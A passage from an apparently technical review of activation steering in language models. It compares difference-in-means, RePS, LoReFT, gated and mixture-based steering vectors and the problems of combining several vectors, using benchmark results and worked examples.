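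They then trained vectors on instructions from IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a script can check, such as writing only in lower case or wrapping the answer in quotation marks. The steered model did not see the instruction. Gemma 2 9B met the requirement 11.4 per cent of the time without steering and 13.4 per cent with a vector applied at one layer with constant strength. It reached 66.1 per cent with a vector whose strength depended on the current activation, and 85.7 per cent with a written instruction. The other three models showed the same gap.

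A constant vector may still be capable of the task. When Heyman and Vandeputte added one at every layer instead of at a single layer, it reached 50.4 per cent on Gemma. On Mistral 7B it reached 69.2 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for vectors of variable strength at every layer. They suspect that later layers redistribute the constant vector's effect to the tokens that need it. They also left the overall strength of both kinds of vector at 1 instead of tuning it. On AxBench's concepts, which concern topics and content more than format, the best single-layer vectors of both kinds scored 0.90 on Gemma 2 9B. Constant strength at a single layer therefore seems to be a serious handicap for format requirements, but much less of one for concepts.

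However it is trained, a fixed vector cannot take in a detail that changes from one request to the next. Five of the format types in the IFEval test need such a detail, for example whether the response should have two sections or three. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, ran into the same problem with requests to end on a particular sentence. They averaged over examples with different required endings, and the resulting vector probably failed to capture any one of them. Fitting a separate vector for each ending would mean a new vector for nearly every request.

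### What subtraction misses

A single required word, such as "hooray", doesn't have that problem because it is the same in every example. But difference-in-means may still fail to find the right vector.

If two 100-token answers have different activations at only two positions, averaging over all tokens leaves 2 per cent of the difference. Xu and colleagues don't say which positions they average over, and they refer to AxBench and the RePS paper for settings they don't list, so their experiment may not have worked exactly this way.

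Multiplying the vector by 50 restores a small difference to full size, but it also multiplies any accidental differences between the answers. If what remains of these after averaging is as large as the useful part and at right angles to it, the vector points 45 degrees away from where it should. Averaging removes far less of the useful part for enthusiasm, which affects words throughout an answer.

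A worse problem arises because the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The model predicts "hooray" at the token just before the word. If the two training answers are identical up to that point, their activations there are identical too, and subtracting them gives exactly zero. All of the difference comes from the word itself and what follows, so the vector captures the model's state just after processing "hooray" and misses the state that leads to writing it.

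For enthusiasm, the two states are nearly the same, because a text that has been enthusiastic so far will usually continue that way. But having just said "hooray" is, if anything, a reason not to say it again. This would explain why the same procedure works at L1 and L2 and collapses at L3. Making the answers as similar as possible is sensible for isolating a concept, but it would then be a bad way to prepare data for a required word. Xu and colleagues didn't test this mechanism, and it applies in full only when the answers are identical up to that word.

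Stolfo and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They append a request such as "please include the word hooray" to 20 unrelated prompts and subtract the activations for the same prompts without the request. This gives a difference-in-means vector for the request rather than for the text the model writes in response.

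Vectors built this way made Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B include the required word noticeably more often, whether or not the prompt asked for it. Both models are small and date from 2024, but the result shows that subtraction can find a useful direction for a single word.

It isn't a clean demonstration, because Stolfo and colleagues keep the steering direction fixed but vary the strength. At each token, they measure how far the activation already extends along that direction and add enough to bring it to its average value on prompts that contain the request. If that average is 3, they add 2 when the current value is 1 and nothing when it is already 3. They then adjust the target value with a small search. Some of the improvement could therefore come from varying the strength instead of adding a constant.

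Their attempts to exclude words show how easily subtraction can isolate the wrong feature. They first used vectors for requests such as "ensure the word does not appear in the answer". When projected onto the vocabulary, these vectors favoured the word that the model was supposed to avoid. The vectors had apparently captured which word the request mentioned, but not that the request was negative. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked much better.

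Steering toward a word also requires choosing what to compare it with. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which steers models from one word to another, points out that it often isn't clear what examples to write for such targets. To move from "bank" to "treasury", it uses a list of clues for each word. Both lists include clues that fit either word, such as money and finance, but "teller" appears only in the list for "bank" and "bonds" only in the list for "treasury". The shared clues should cancel, leaving the difference between the words. "Hooray" has no such obvious counterpart, and text without the word is a poor comparison because almost all text lacks it.

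### RePS separates the explanations

RePS tests fairly directly whether difference-in-means scored almost nothing because it is a fixed vector. RePS is also a fixed vector, and Xu and colleagues applied it at the same layer. The main difference is that RePS is trained on outputs, which rewards the vector for making the right answer more likely, including at the token where the model chooses "hooray". On Gemma, this raised the L3 score from 0.07 to 1.72, so the use of a fixed vector cannot explain the low difference-in-means score.

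RePS still scores well below prompting, which scored 3.14. Some of that gap seems to come from less fluent text. At L3 on Gemma, RePS has an average fluency rating of 3.0, compared with 3.7 for both the unsteered and the prompted model. Steering strongly enough to produce a rare word, then continuing at that strength for the rest of the response, would be expected to reduce fluency. But a badly chosen direction could also reduce it, and the ratings aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

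The results on the other models are harder to explain. On Llama, RePS leaves the text in fairly good condition at L3, with average ratings of 3.9 for instruction and 3.4 for fluency, but the concept rating is only 0.9. Stronger steering might have helped there. On Qwen, the instruction and fluency ratings have already fallen to 3.2 and 3.1, but the model still mostly omits the word, and the concept rating is 1.0.

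These differences may partly reflect the search settings. The chosen RePS strengths range from 10 to 24 on Gemma and from 1 to 8 on Qwen and Llama. Activations can differ in size between models, so a strength of 8 on Qwen is not necessarily weaker than 10 on Gemma. But the chosen strength for four of Qwen's L3 targets was 8, the highest value that appears for that model, so a higher one might have worked better.

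The choice of layer is another possible cause. Xu and colleagues steer each model at one layer for all levels, while Stolfo and colleagues choose a layer for each instruction, often a much later one. For Phi-3, they chose layers between 16 and 28 for format and language instructions. A required word is closer to the model's final output than a general attitude is, so a later layer may well suit it better. Xu and colleagues acknowledge they may not have found the best settings, particularly at L2 and L3.

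Two experiments would help show how much of the remaining gap comes from the form of the intervention and how much from the way the vector is estimated. The first would fit difference-in-means vectors for SteerEval's L3 targets at the end of a prompt that requests the word, and add them with a constant strength. The second would train the RePS vector with a strength that can vary between tokens. If the first closed most of the gap, better estimation would be enough, but if only the second did, the constant strength would be the main problem.

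### Why steer towards a word at all?

An engineer who needs a response to contain "hooray" can ask for it in the prompt. To guarantee the word, they can use constrained decoding, in which a program restricts which tokens the model may output and can force a required string. Searching for a steering vector and a strength takes much more work than either method, and the result is unreliable. The objection to using steering for this purpose is therefore right.

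Still, steering can help where a written instruction fails. In one example from Stolfo and colleagues, a model told not to use the word "step" wrote "By following these steps" anyway, and subtracting the vector for "step" removed the word. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, adding a constant vector to the written instruction raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on format requirements from 85.7 to 91.5 per cent, even though the same vector was nearly useless alone.

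A sensible way to control length is to state the limit in the prompt and add a steering vector for general brevity. Stolfo and colleagues considered it impractical to fit a vector for every possible limit, so they fitted one for brevity. As they raised its strength from 0 to 40, Phi-3's outline of a film plot shrank from 324 words to 23. The effect on the number of sentences was uneven (nine at strength 5 and ten at strength 10), so raising the strength is a poor way to get exactly four sentences. But when the prompt stated a maximum of one to five sentences, adding the brevity vector made the model comply more often.

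The objection also makes SteerEval's results harder to interpret. Between L2 and L3, the target becomes more specific, but it also changes from a meaning to a string of characters. It becomes rarer too, because the instructions for creating L3 targets require features that are unlikely to appear naturally. The word "however" is just as specific as "hooray" but would presumably be much easier to produce. SteerEval also has no separate level for targets that are very specific in meaning but don't require any particular word, such as enthusiasm about an object's craftsmanship but not its price.

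This limits how far the benchmark can support the claim by Shi and colleagues that fixed vectors are hard to adapt to fine-grained concepts. The results support the claim well for difference-in-means and partly for RePS if "fine-grained" means an exact word, but the small change from L1 to L2 offers little support if it means a particular way of expressing something.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. A script could check most L3 targets, but Xu and colleagues use the same judge as for the other levels, and the judge is instructed to give a passing mention a concept rating of 2. A flawless answer that uses "hooray" once might therefore be rated 2, 4 and 4, for a score of 3.0. Prompting scores near 3 at L3, which could mean that it almost always succeeds, though the same score at L1 would not mean this. The judge's concept ratings agree more closely with human ones at L3 than at L1, with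 correlations of 0.96 and 0.81 on 432 responses.

Human reviewers approved 94.1 per cent of the training and test items they sampled, so the synthetic data seem to contain few outright errors, though they may not resemble what users ask for. There are only eight targets per level in each domain, and all three models date from 2024 and have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The collapse of difference-in-means is too large and consistent for these limits to explain. The smaller differences, such as those between L1 and L2 or between domains, could easily change with another set of targets.

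## What do modules trained for one behaviour add, and what do they cost?

RePS scored far above difference-in-means on required words, even though both methods add a constant vector. Training an edit and making it depend on the input are separate choices. Papers often make both changes at once, so either could explain a better score.

### LoReFT rewrites a few coordinates

The best-known module that combines the two is LoReFT, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced as a cheap form of fine-tuning. It grew out of an experiment for finding where a model stores a concept. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy part of the activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes accordingly. LoReFT computes the new values instead of copying them from a second run:

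h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix whose r rows are perpendicular, unit-length directions in activation space. Rh gives the current coordinates of the activation h along those directions, and Wh + b gives the target coordinates. Rᵀ turns the difference into an edit of the full activation. This edit changes the activation only along those directions.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the first measures formality. Let r = 1, R = (1, 0), W = (0.5, 0) and b = 3. An activation of (2, 5) has a formality of 2 and a target of 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4, so the module changes it to (4, 5). An activation of (6, 5) already has its target formality of 6, so the module doesn't change it. Adding a fixed vector of (2, 0) would also change the first activation to (4, 5), but it would change the second to (8, 5).

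If W equals R, h cancels out of the bracket and LoReFT adds the constant Rᵀb. Adding a fixed vector is therefore a special case of LoReFT, at least at the tokens LoReFT edits.

Engineers train R, W and b on the next-token loss, which falls as each token of the example responses becomes more probable. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues used only the responses that show the concept and discarded the negative examples.

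LoReFT edits a set number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt and none of the tokens that the model writes. The edit still influences the response, because later tokens draw on information from the prompt. The edit depends on the question but not on the answer, so it can't stop influencing the response once "hooray" has appeared. But unlike a steering vector, it isn't applied again at every new token.

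The original tests of LoReFT mostly covered reasoning and instruction following. On early Llama models, it almost always outperformed other fine-tuning methods that train few parameters. It trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to a model's weights.

### Training a vector that stays fixed

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, trains one vector, w, of length one. During training, the dot product of w with each token's activation, or zero if that is negative, measures how strongly the token shows the concept. Training adds w at a strength set by the average of the k highest scores in the text. It minimises the model's error in predicting the concept response, plus a penalty on scores outside the top k. The same vector is therefore used both to detect the concept and to produce it.

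The strength therefore varies with the text during training, but at run time Wu and colleagues add w at a constant strength, just as they do with a difference-in-means vector.

RePS uses a different loss. In the paper that introduced it, Wu and colleagues trained on pairs of answers to the same question. One question asks for minor noble houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is online gambling. The ordinary answer is a plain list. The steered answer compares the houses to slot machines and roulette chips. With the vector added, training compares the two answers through

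Δ = β × (average log-probability per token of the steered answer) − (average log-probability per token of the ordinary answer)

and minimises −log σ(Δ), where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the steered answer becomes likelier relative to the ordinary one. A second term rewards the opposite preference when the edit removes the direction from the activations instead of adding it. The strength is also drawn at random for each training step, from 2 to 20 on the Gemma 2 models, so that the vector works over a range of strengths.

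The weight β is the ordinary answer's log-probability minus the steered answer's, both under the unsteered model, with a minimum of 1. As the formula is written, β can be very large. If the ordinary answer has a total log-probability of −60 and the gambling answer −160, β is 100. The steered answer's term then counts a hundred times as much as the other, so RePS trains mostly by making the steered answer likelier, as the standard next-token loss also does. This may be why Wu and colleagues found that the two losses produce vectors pointing in similar directions, though they say they don't fully understand why RePS does better.

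RePS in this form is a fixed vector at run time. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also classifies it as a steering vector applied by addition. The name is ambiguous because the same loss can train LoRA or LoReFT, but the SteerEval comparison used the fixed vector.

### One form, very different scores

The table gives AxBench scores, out of 2, for held-in concepts. Each column uses the 500 concepts for layer 20 of that column's model.

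| Method | Trained for the concept? | Edit at run time | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | No | Fixed vector | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference-in-means | No, averaged | Fixed vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | Fixed vector | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Next-token loss, random strengths | Yes | Fixed vector | 0.568 | 0.788 |
| RePS | Yes | Fixed vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
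| LoReFT | Yes | Depends on the prompt | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Prompting | No | None | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The five fixed vectors all act at the same layer, but their scores on the 9B model range from 0.191 to 0.892. The form of the edit can't explain that range. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also trained a plain vector on the next-token loss without random strengths, and it scored 0.024. In the RePS paper, the same kind of vector trained on the same kind of loss scored 0.788 with random strengths and a new search for good training settings. Switching from that loss to RePS added only 0.10.

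Some of this reflects how the researchers chose their training settings. AxBench chose settings for ReFT-r1 and the plain vector by how well each detected the concept, while the RePS paper chose settings by steering score. ReFT-r1 might have scored higher if its settings had been chosen by steering score.

How well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers. In AxBench, a linear classifier trained on the 9B model's activations ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 93 per cent of the time, but steering along the classifier's direction scored only 0.108. Difference-in-means was slightly better at detection, and its steering score was still only 0.322. As with "hooray", a direction that marks the concept in finished text may not be the one that makes the model write it.

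LoReFT's results are less clear. It scores higher than the RePS vector on the smaller model and lower on the larger one. It also acts at four layers instead of one, and AxBench didn't search for its best strength. In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues searched for that strength and trained LoReFT with the RePS loss. It then scored 0.805 on the 2B model and 0.757 on the 9B model, which left the order of LoReFT and the RePS vector unchanged on both.

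The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. At layer 10 of the 2B model, the RePS vector scored 0.756, beating prompting's 0.698. At layer 31 of the 9B model, it scored only 0.624. Layer 31 was tested on a different list of concepts, but prompting scored almost the same on both lists, so the later layer probably explains the lower score.

The fixed vector's lead over the modules was larger on the newer Gemma 3 models. The RePS vector scored 1.230 on the 12B model and 1.269 on the 27B model, compared with 0.714 and 0.436 for LoReFT at its best and 1.486 and 1.547 for prompting. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table because the tests used 100 concepts and longer responses. Wu and colleagues say that getting reasonable results from LoReFT on the 27B model would take an impractical number of tuning runs, so its low score there is weak evidence against input-dependent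 edits, but it shows that a more flexible module can be harder to train.

### Keeping the direction and varying the strength

A gate is a smaller step away from a fixed vector. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, use the rule

h' = h + αd, where α = w·h + b

The direction d is the same for every input, but the strength α is a linear function of the current activation, so it can differ at every token and layer.

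To make a model answer coding problems in C++, Hsu and colleagues first collect 200 prompts, half asking for C++ and half for Python. At each layer, they train a classifier to tell the two apart and use its direction as d. They then take ten coding problems that don't mention a language and pair each with a C++ solution. With the model and d frozen, they train w and b at every layer on the next-token loss over those solutions. The gate sets the steering strength, so they don't have to search for one afterwards.

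The strength can also be negative. In the earlier example, three inputs need pushes along (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0), and the steering vector is (0.8, 0.6). Reversing the vector for the third input changes the effect from −0.8 to +0.8. This requires a linear function of the activation that is negative for the third input and positive for the other two, and there may be no such function.

In one demonstration, Hsu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B fill in a structured record with three fields. The gate made the sentiment more positive in one field and more negative in another, and left the third an exact copy of the source text. Steering at a constant strength can only shift the whole record in one direction.

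The gate beat a constant strength in nearly every pairing of 11 tasks with four models of up to 70 billion parameters. The tasks included step-by-step reasoning, translation and avoiding repetition. The gate also matched or beat LoRA and a variant of ReFT when each method had only ten example responses to learn from.

In this comparison, the gate can vary the strength across both tokens and layers, whereas the constant method uses one number throughout. Varying the strength by layer may matter a lot. When Hsu and colleagues tried DSAS, an earlier gated method that multiplies all its gates by one shared number, it did no better than a constant strength, which they attribute partly to the shared number. A useful control would fix w at zero and train only b, leaving a separate constant for each layer.

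Another of their results casts doubt on how much the direction itself contributes. On several tasks, the gate could steer the model even when d was a random direction or a single neuron at each layer, though usually less well. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with activations 4,096 numbers wide, so its gates contain about 131,000 trained numbers. That is enough to compensate for a badly chosen direction on some tasks, but it is also a lot to fit on ten examples. With only 50 test prompts per task, a success rate near 50 per cent also has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

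However, Hsu and colleagues found that the sensible direction could also reliably detect the concept in a prompt, while the directions learned by ReFT and LoRA were only slightly better than random ones at this. An engineer could therefore use the same vector to monitor a behaviour and control it.

### Learning the strength from a prompt

The variable-strength vectors in the tests of format requirements come from a similar method, which Heyman and Vandeputte call Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). A PSR model also adds one direction with a strength computed from the activation. Hsu and colleagues train on finished responses, while PSR learns to reproduce a steering prompt's effect on the activations, using cases where the prompt worked.

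Heyman and Vandeputte report that PSR beats existing steering methods, particularly when only highly coherent text is compared. They say it compares well with prompting on AxBench and at giving the model a persona. It still trails prompting on format requirements, which they attribute to instructions too complex for a single direction to represent.

Gates have not always helped. In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues tried two, one that computes the steering strength from each activation and one that picks it from a short list. Both gave insignificant gains and slowed the model down. They also tried stopping the steering after a number of steps, or applying it only where a classifier found too little of the concept, with negligible benefit. They describe these experiments as exploratory and don't give scores.

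The results may disagree because the tests used different targets. Wu and colleagues tested their gates on AxBench's concepts, where Heyman and Vandeputte also found little difference between constant and variable steering strengths. The gate's advantage is clear on targets that need steering at particular tokens, such as a closing quotation mark or a field in a record.

### Mixing several directions

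A gate can't help when two inputs need directions at right angles. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes a new direction for each question to stop models from answering harmful requests and stating falsehoods. It first checks whether the question needs steering. Earlier methods for strengthening refusals also made models reject many harmless questions.

For the first stage, they collect questions that do need steering and use principal component analysis to find a small subspace that captures most of the variation in their activations. For a new question, they measure how much of its activation lies in this subspace:

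s = ‖Vᵀ(h − μ)‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

Here μ is the average activation of the collected questions and V holds the directions of the subspace. If h − μ is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, s is 9/25, or 0.36. Steering runs at full strength if s reaches a cut-off that nearly all the collected questions pass, and weakens quickly below it. If the cut-off excludes the lowest 5 per cent of those questions and the fall-off is quadratic, a question whose s is at the 1st percentile gets (1/5)² of the full strength, or 4 per cent.

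This gate doesn't need examples of ordinary questions, though engineers can use them. Weng and colleagues point out that AlphaSteer, an earlier method, trains on 12,000 such examples.

The second stage builds the steering vector. Each training question has a good and a bad answer, and the difference between their activations gives a direction. Weng and colleagues sort these directions into clusters, rather than averaging them all, and keep the centre of each cluster as an "expert". A small trained network compares a new question's activation with the experts and mixes the experts in proportion to how well each one fits. Another trained part then makes a small correction within a limited set of directions.

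In the three-input example, one cluster might contain (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with its centre at (0.9, 0.3), and the other would contain only (−1, 0). If the network always selected the right expert, the effects would be +0.9, +0.9 and +1.0. Clustering helps because it averages only directions that point roughly the same way.

Weng and colleagues report that FineSteer performs better overall than earlier steering methods on safety and truthfulness tests, with little loss on ordinary questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, they report a 7.6 per cent improvement with Llama 3. Safety and truthfulness are broad behaviours, though. "Fine-grained" in the paper's title refers to adapting the edit to each question, not to having a specific target. The method computes its vector once from the prompt and adds it to every token, so it isn't designed to place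 a word or end a list after three items.

### The bill for 500 concepts

In LoReFT, R and W each contain r × d numbers and b contains r, where d is the width of the residual stream. Gemma 2 9B has a width of 3,584. At rank 4, a module for one layer has

2rd + r = 2 × 4 × 3,584 + 4 = 28,676 parameters

Modules for 500 concepts need about 14 million parameters per layer. AxBench used four layers, which brings the total to 57 million, assuming that each module shares its parameters across the tokens it edits in a layer. That is about 0.6 per cent of the size of the language model, or roughly 115 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Five hundred fixed vectors would need 1.8 million parameters, so storage is not a serious objection to either method.

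Synthetic data are not expensive either. At the AxBench price of about 0.8 cents per concept, examples for all 500 concepts would cost about four dollars. Wu and colleagues found that ReFT-r1's performance levelled off once it had enough examples, so fewer than 144 examples might be enough. The low price depends on a cheap language model being able to write good examples from a short description. This is plausible for gambling terms but less so for a company's house style, where someone would have to collect or check the examples.

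Training takes longer. Wu and colleagues needed five to eight minutes per concept for RePS, so training 500 concepts one at a time on one processor would take about 42 to 67 hours. Choosing the steering strength adds to this, because testing 14 strengths on five instructions requires 70 responses and 210 ratings from the judge model per concept, or 105,000 ratings for all 500.

Most of the other tuning doesn't have to be repeated for each concept. For each method on the Gemma 2 models, Wu and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings on three concepts, then used the best combination for all the other concepts. A new language model does need a new search, which took 168 runs per method on Gemma 3, partly because some layers were much easier to steer than others. Settings chosen on only three concepts may also work badly for some of the rest.

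These drawbacks are reasonable for a company that wants to control a few dozen behaviours and knows in advance what they are. They are much harder to accept when a user types in a new requirement and expects an answer within seconds, which is where Shi and colleagues' objection to task-specific modules is strongest. Combining behaviours may require yet more training, since gates trained jointly do better than separately trained ones in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026).

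A module trained for gambling terms does not help someone who needs one for biochemistry, but a large collection of trained vectors can help produce vectors for new concepts. In an exploratory experiment, Wu and colleagues fitted ReFT-r1 vectors to about 16,000 concepts and trained a language model to predict each vector from the concept's description. On 500 held-out concepts, the predicted vectors scored 0.415 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.466 on Gemma 2 9B. These scores were substantially lower than the 0.509 and 0.630 for vectors fitted directly to those concepts, but still higher than those of difference-in-means vectors computed from 144 examples of each concept.

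## What happens when several steering vectors are added together?

Nobody would need to train gates for each combination of behaviours if it were enough to fit one vector for formality and another for brevity, and add both to the residual stream. For any number of behaviours, the rule is

h' = h + Σ αᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i and αᵢ is its strength. A library of 20 vectors would then cover 190 pairs and 1,140 triples of behaviours with no further training.

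Adding steering vectors together can go wrong in three ways. If their directions overlap, pushing along one also pushes along or against another. If the vectors differ in length, the longest can dominate. And if they are added at different layers, the later ones act on activations that the earlier ones have already shifted.

### Concise experts and casual empathy

In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured these overlaps before proposing to rotate activations instead of adding vectors to them. They fitted difference-in-means vectors for five tones of voice on Llama 3.2 3B. At layer 14, the cosine similarity was −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic".

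Let c and e be the concise and expert vectors, each scaled to length one, and add both at strength 1. The push along the concise direction is the dot product of the sum with c:

(c + e)·c = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55

The push along e is also 0.55, so each behaviour gets just over half the push it would get alone. For casual and empathetic, the same calculation gives 1 + 0.46 = 1.46, so each push overshoots by almost half, which can degrade the text.

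Changing the strengths corrects both errors. The concise and expert vectors each need a strength of 1/0.55 = 1.82, which increases the length of the total edit from 1.05 to 1.91. The casual and empathetic vectors need only 0.68 each, which gives a total edit of length 1.17. Two vectors at right angles would need an edit of length 1.41. Opposed vectors therefore require a larger edit to produce the same two pushes, and larger edits are more likely to damage the text.

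Now suppose that the concise vector is three times as long as the expert one, and an engineer adds both at strength 1 without rescaling them. The push along the expert direction becomes

1 + 3 × (−0.45) = −0.35

Adding the "concise" and "expert" vectors now pushes the model away from "expert". For this pair, the reversal begins when one vector is more than 2.2 times as long as the other.

That ratio is hypothetical for the concise and expert vectors. Ghasemi and colleagues give exact ratios for vectors for personality traits, such as humour and empathy. At layer 7, the longest of these was 2.8 times the length of the shortest, but the ratio fell to 1.4 by layer 14 and was 1.6 by layer 21. The tone vectors were more even in length, so a reversal in the middle layers seems unlikely. Scaling all the vectors to length one also removes the problem.

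Ghasemi and colleagues describe choosing the strengths as a search that gets harder with each added behaviour. A search is needed because it is hard to know which pushes will produce the desired text. If the pushes are already known, the strengths can be calculated directly. For example, three desired pushes give three linear equations in three strengths, and these have one solution unless one of the vectors is a combination of the others.

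### Pushes and behaviour

The projection of an edit onto the "concise" direction is only a proxy for how concise the answer will be. The later layers determine the effect, and the direction that shortens an answer most may differ from the vector fitted for conciseness.

A cosine also depends on how the researchers elicited each behaviour. Ghasemi and colleagues used a system prompt that asked for advanced terminology and research citations to elicit "expert", and one that asked for extreme verbosity to elicit the opposite of "concise". Some of the −0.45 may arise because expert answers of this kind are long. The angle alone doesn't show whether two requirements are incompatible. In the same work, the vectors for honesty and dishonesty had a cosine of about −0.52, averaged over layers, which is close to −0.45 even though an answer can easily be both brief and expert but can't be both honest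 and dishonest.

Tests of the generated text show that adding vectors works less well as the number of behaviours grows. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 10 for every target tone. Ghasemi and colleagues added the vectors at a single layer, and the table shows the average gain over the unsteered model and the share of target tones that improved.

| Model | One tone | Two tones | Three tones |
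|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.95 (95%) | +0.66 (49%) | +0.27 (35%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.78 (97%) | +0.93 (56%) | +0.41 (40%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.94 (93%) | +0.69 (47%) | +0.58 (40%) |

Some of this decline is an artefact. On Llama 3.2 3B, the unsteered model's average score rises from 3.80 for single tones to 5.06 for pairs. Each tone appears equally often in both cases, so the average should stay the same. The judge may rate a tone differently when it rates two at once. The higher starting point leaves about a fifth less room for improvement, but the gain falls by two thirds.

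Another cause is that the behaviours share a limit on total steering strength. Ghasemi and colleagues raised the strength for each combination until the text began to lose coherence. If coherence depends on the total length of the edit, two vectors at right angles can each have only 71 per cent of the strength available to one vector alone, and three can each have 58 per cent. Adding behaviours would therefore weaken each of them even if their vectors didn't overlap.

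In a test that combined humour with sycophancy on Llama 3.1 8B, the average score for the two traits ranged from 0.7 to 6.1, depending on the layer. The highest score came at layer 16, where coherence fell to 50 out of 100 and much of the output was gibberish.

### Adding vectors at different layers

An engineer can avoid adding two vectors to the same activation by placing them at different layers. Let F stand for the layers between the two edits. After the second edit, the activation is

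F(h + α₁v₁) + α₂v₂ ≈ F(h) + α₁Jv₁ + α₂v₂

The matrix J contains the derivatives of F at h, so it maps a small change at the earlier layer to the resulting change at the later one. The relevant overlap is therefore between Jv₁ and v₂. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so Jv₁ is the sum of v₁ and the intervening layers' response to it, which can vary with the input.

Vectors placed at different layers may still interfere, and a cosine measured at one layer is at best a rough guide to whether they will. Cosines also change with depth. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the vectors for the same two tones could be almost at right angles at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

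### Early experiments

van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, compared the two arrangements on Llama 2 7B Chat. They fitted vectors for five behaviours: preferring immediate rewards, seeking wealth, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and agreeing with the user's politics. Then they measured how often the model chose the matching answer to two-option questions.

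Merging all five vectors into one at a single layer was "largely unsuccessful". The eight versions tested differed in whether the vectors were summed or averaged, whether they were weighted, and whether the result was added or subtracted. Only the preference for immediate rewards moved substantially in the intended direction. The effect on wealth-seeking mostly disappeared, and opposition to immigration tended to move the wrong way.

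The small effects may have causes other than interference. Four of the eight versions averaged the five vectors, which cuts each one's strength to a fifth. Van der Weij and colleagues accept that other settings, or another way of combining the vectors, might have worked. Ghasemi and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that addition fails as the number of behaviours grows, but the experiment always combined the same five behaviours.

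Putting the five vectors at five neighbouring layers, 11 to 15, worked better. The effects on immediate rewards and wealth-seeking were about as large as with each vector alone. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were weak and erratic, and the vector for political agreement had barely worked even alone. Van der Weij and colleagues had expected edits at earlier layers to disrupt the later ones, but concluded that any disruption did not substantially reduce the effect.

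The design gives little evidence about why two behaviours did well and two did badly. The two that responded weakly were steered at the latest layers, so the choice of layer may have affected the results. All five behaviours also shared one strength setting. When steered separately at layer 15, agreeableness had worked best at 0.5 and the preference for immediate rewards at 2, so no shared value could suit both.

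Stolfo and colleagues had more success using separate layers to combine two instruction-following constraints. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes that result as a side experiment on one model and a small set of prompts. The experiment shows that combining two vectors can work, but not how often it does.

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, studied steering over the course of a response. They steered Mistral 7B towards Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese, together with informality or a safety-related property. They edited every attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier tokens) in every layer, a much more extensive edit than adding a vector at one layer.

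Steering only the first token failed when the target property was a language. When asked for two types of desert, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Steering every token at strength 1 produced a sensible Italian answer, but at strength 4 the answer was a meaningless string of Italian words. The best strength also differed between properties, so using the same strength for several of them is a poor choice.

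Their remedy recalculates the strength at every token. It compares the model's next-token probabilities without steering, p, and with steering at strength 2, q, keeping only the likeliest tokens:

α = min(KL(p‖q), 2)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. Suppose the next word can only be one English word or one Italian word. If steering changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, α is about 1.76. Once the sentence has begun in Italian, steering might change the probabilities only from 0.05 and 0.95 to 0.02 and 0.98, and α falls to about 0.02.

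The strength usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens. This method gave the best balance between control and fluency in most of the combined tests, but the constant-strength version also controlled both properties with little loss of fluency when Scalena and colleagues used the best strength for each. Worked examples in the prompt did worse, because the model picked up their language but mostly ignored the other property.

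### Two studies that seem to disagree

In September 2026, Kang and colleagues reported that simply adding vectors can work reliably if each is applied at the right layer and strength. A month later, in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues reported average scores of 49.6 for constant-strength addition and 72.4 for prompting. The two teams have three members in common, and both tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference.

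Both studies combine a target language with another attribute, use unit-length difference-in-means vectors, and choose the steering strengths using single attributes before combining them. Otherwise, the studies differ a lot.

| | Kang and colleagues | Gurgurov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four, from 8 to 70 billion parameters | Nine, from 2 to 14 billion parameters |
| Where each vector acts | One layer | Every layer |
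| Settings searched for each attribute | Layer and strength | Strength |
| Attributes paired with a language | Conciseness and one safety-related attribute | 14 behaviours, some safety-related |
| Questions | English | Mostly in several languages |
| Maximum response | 64 tokens, or 512 with conciseness | 256 tokens |

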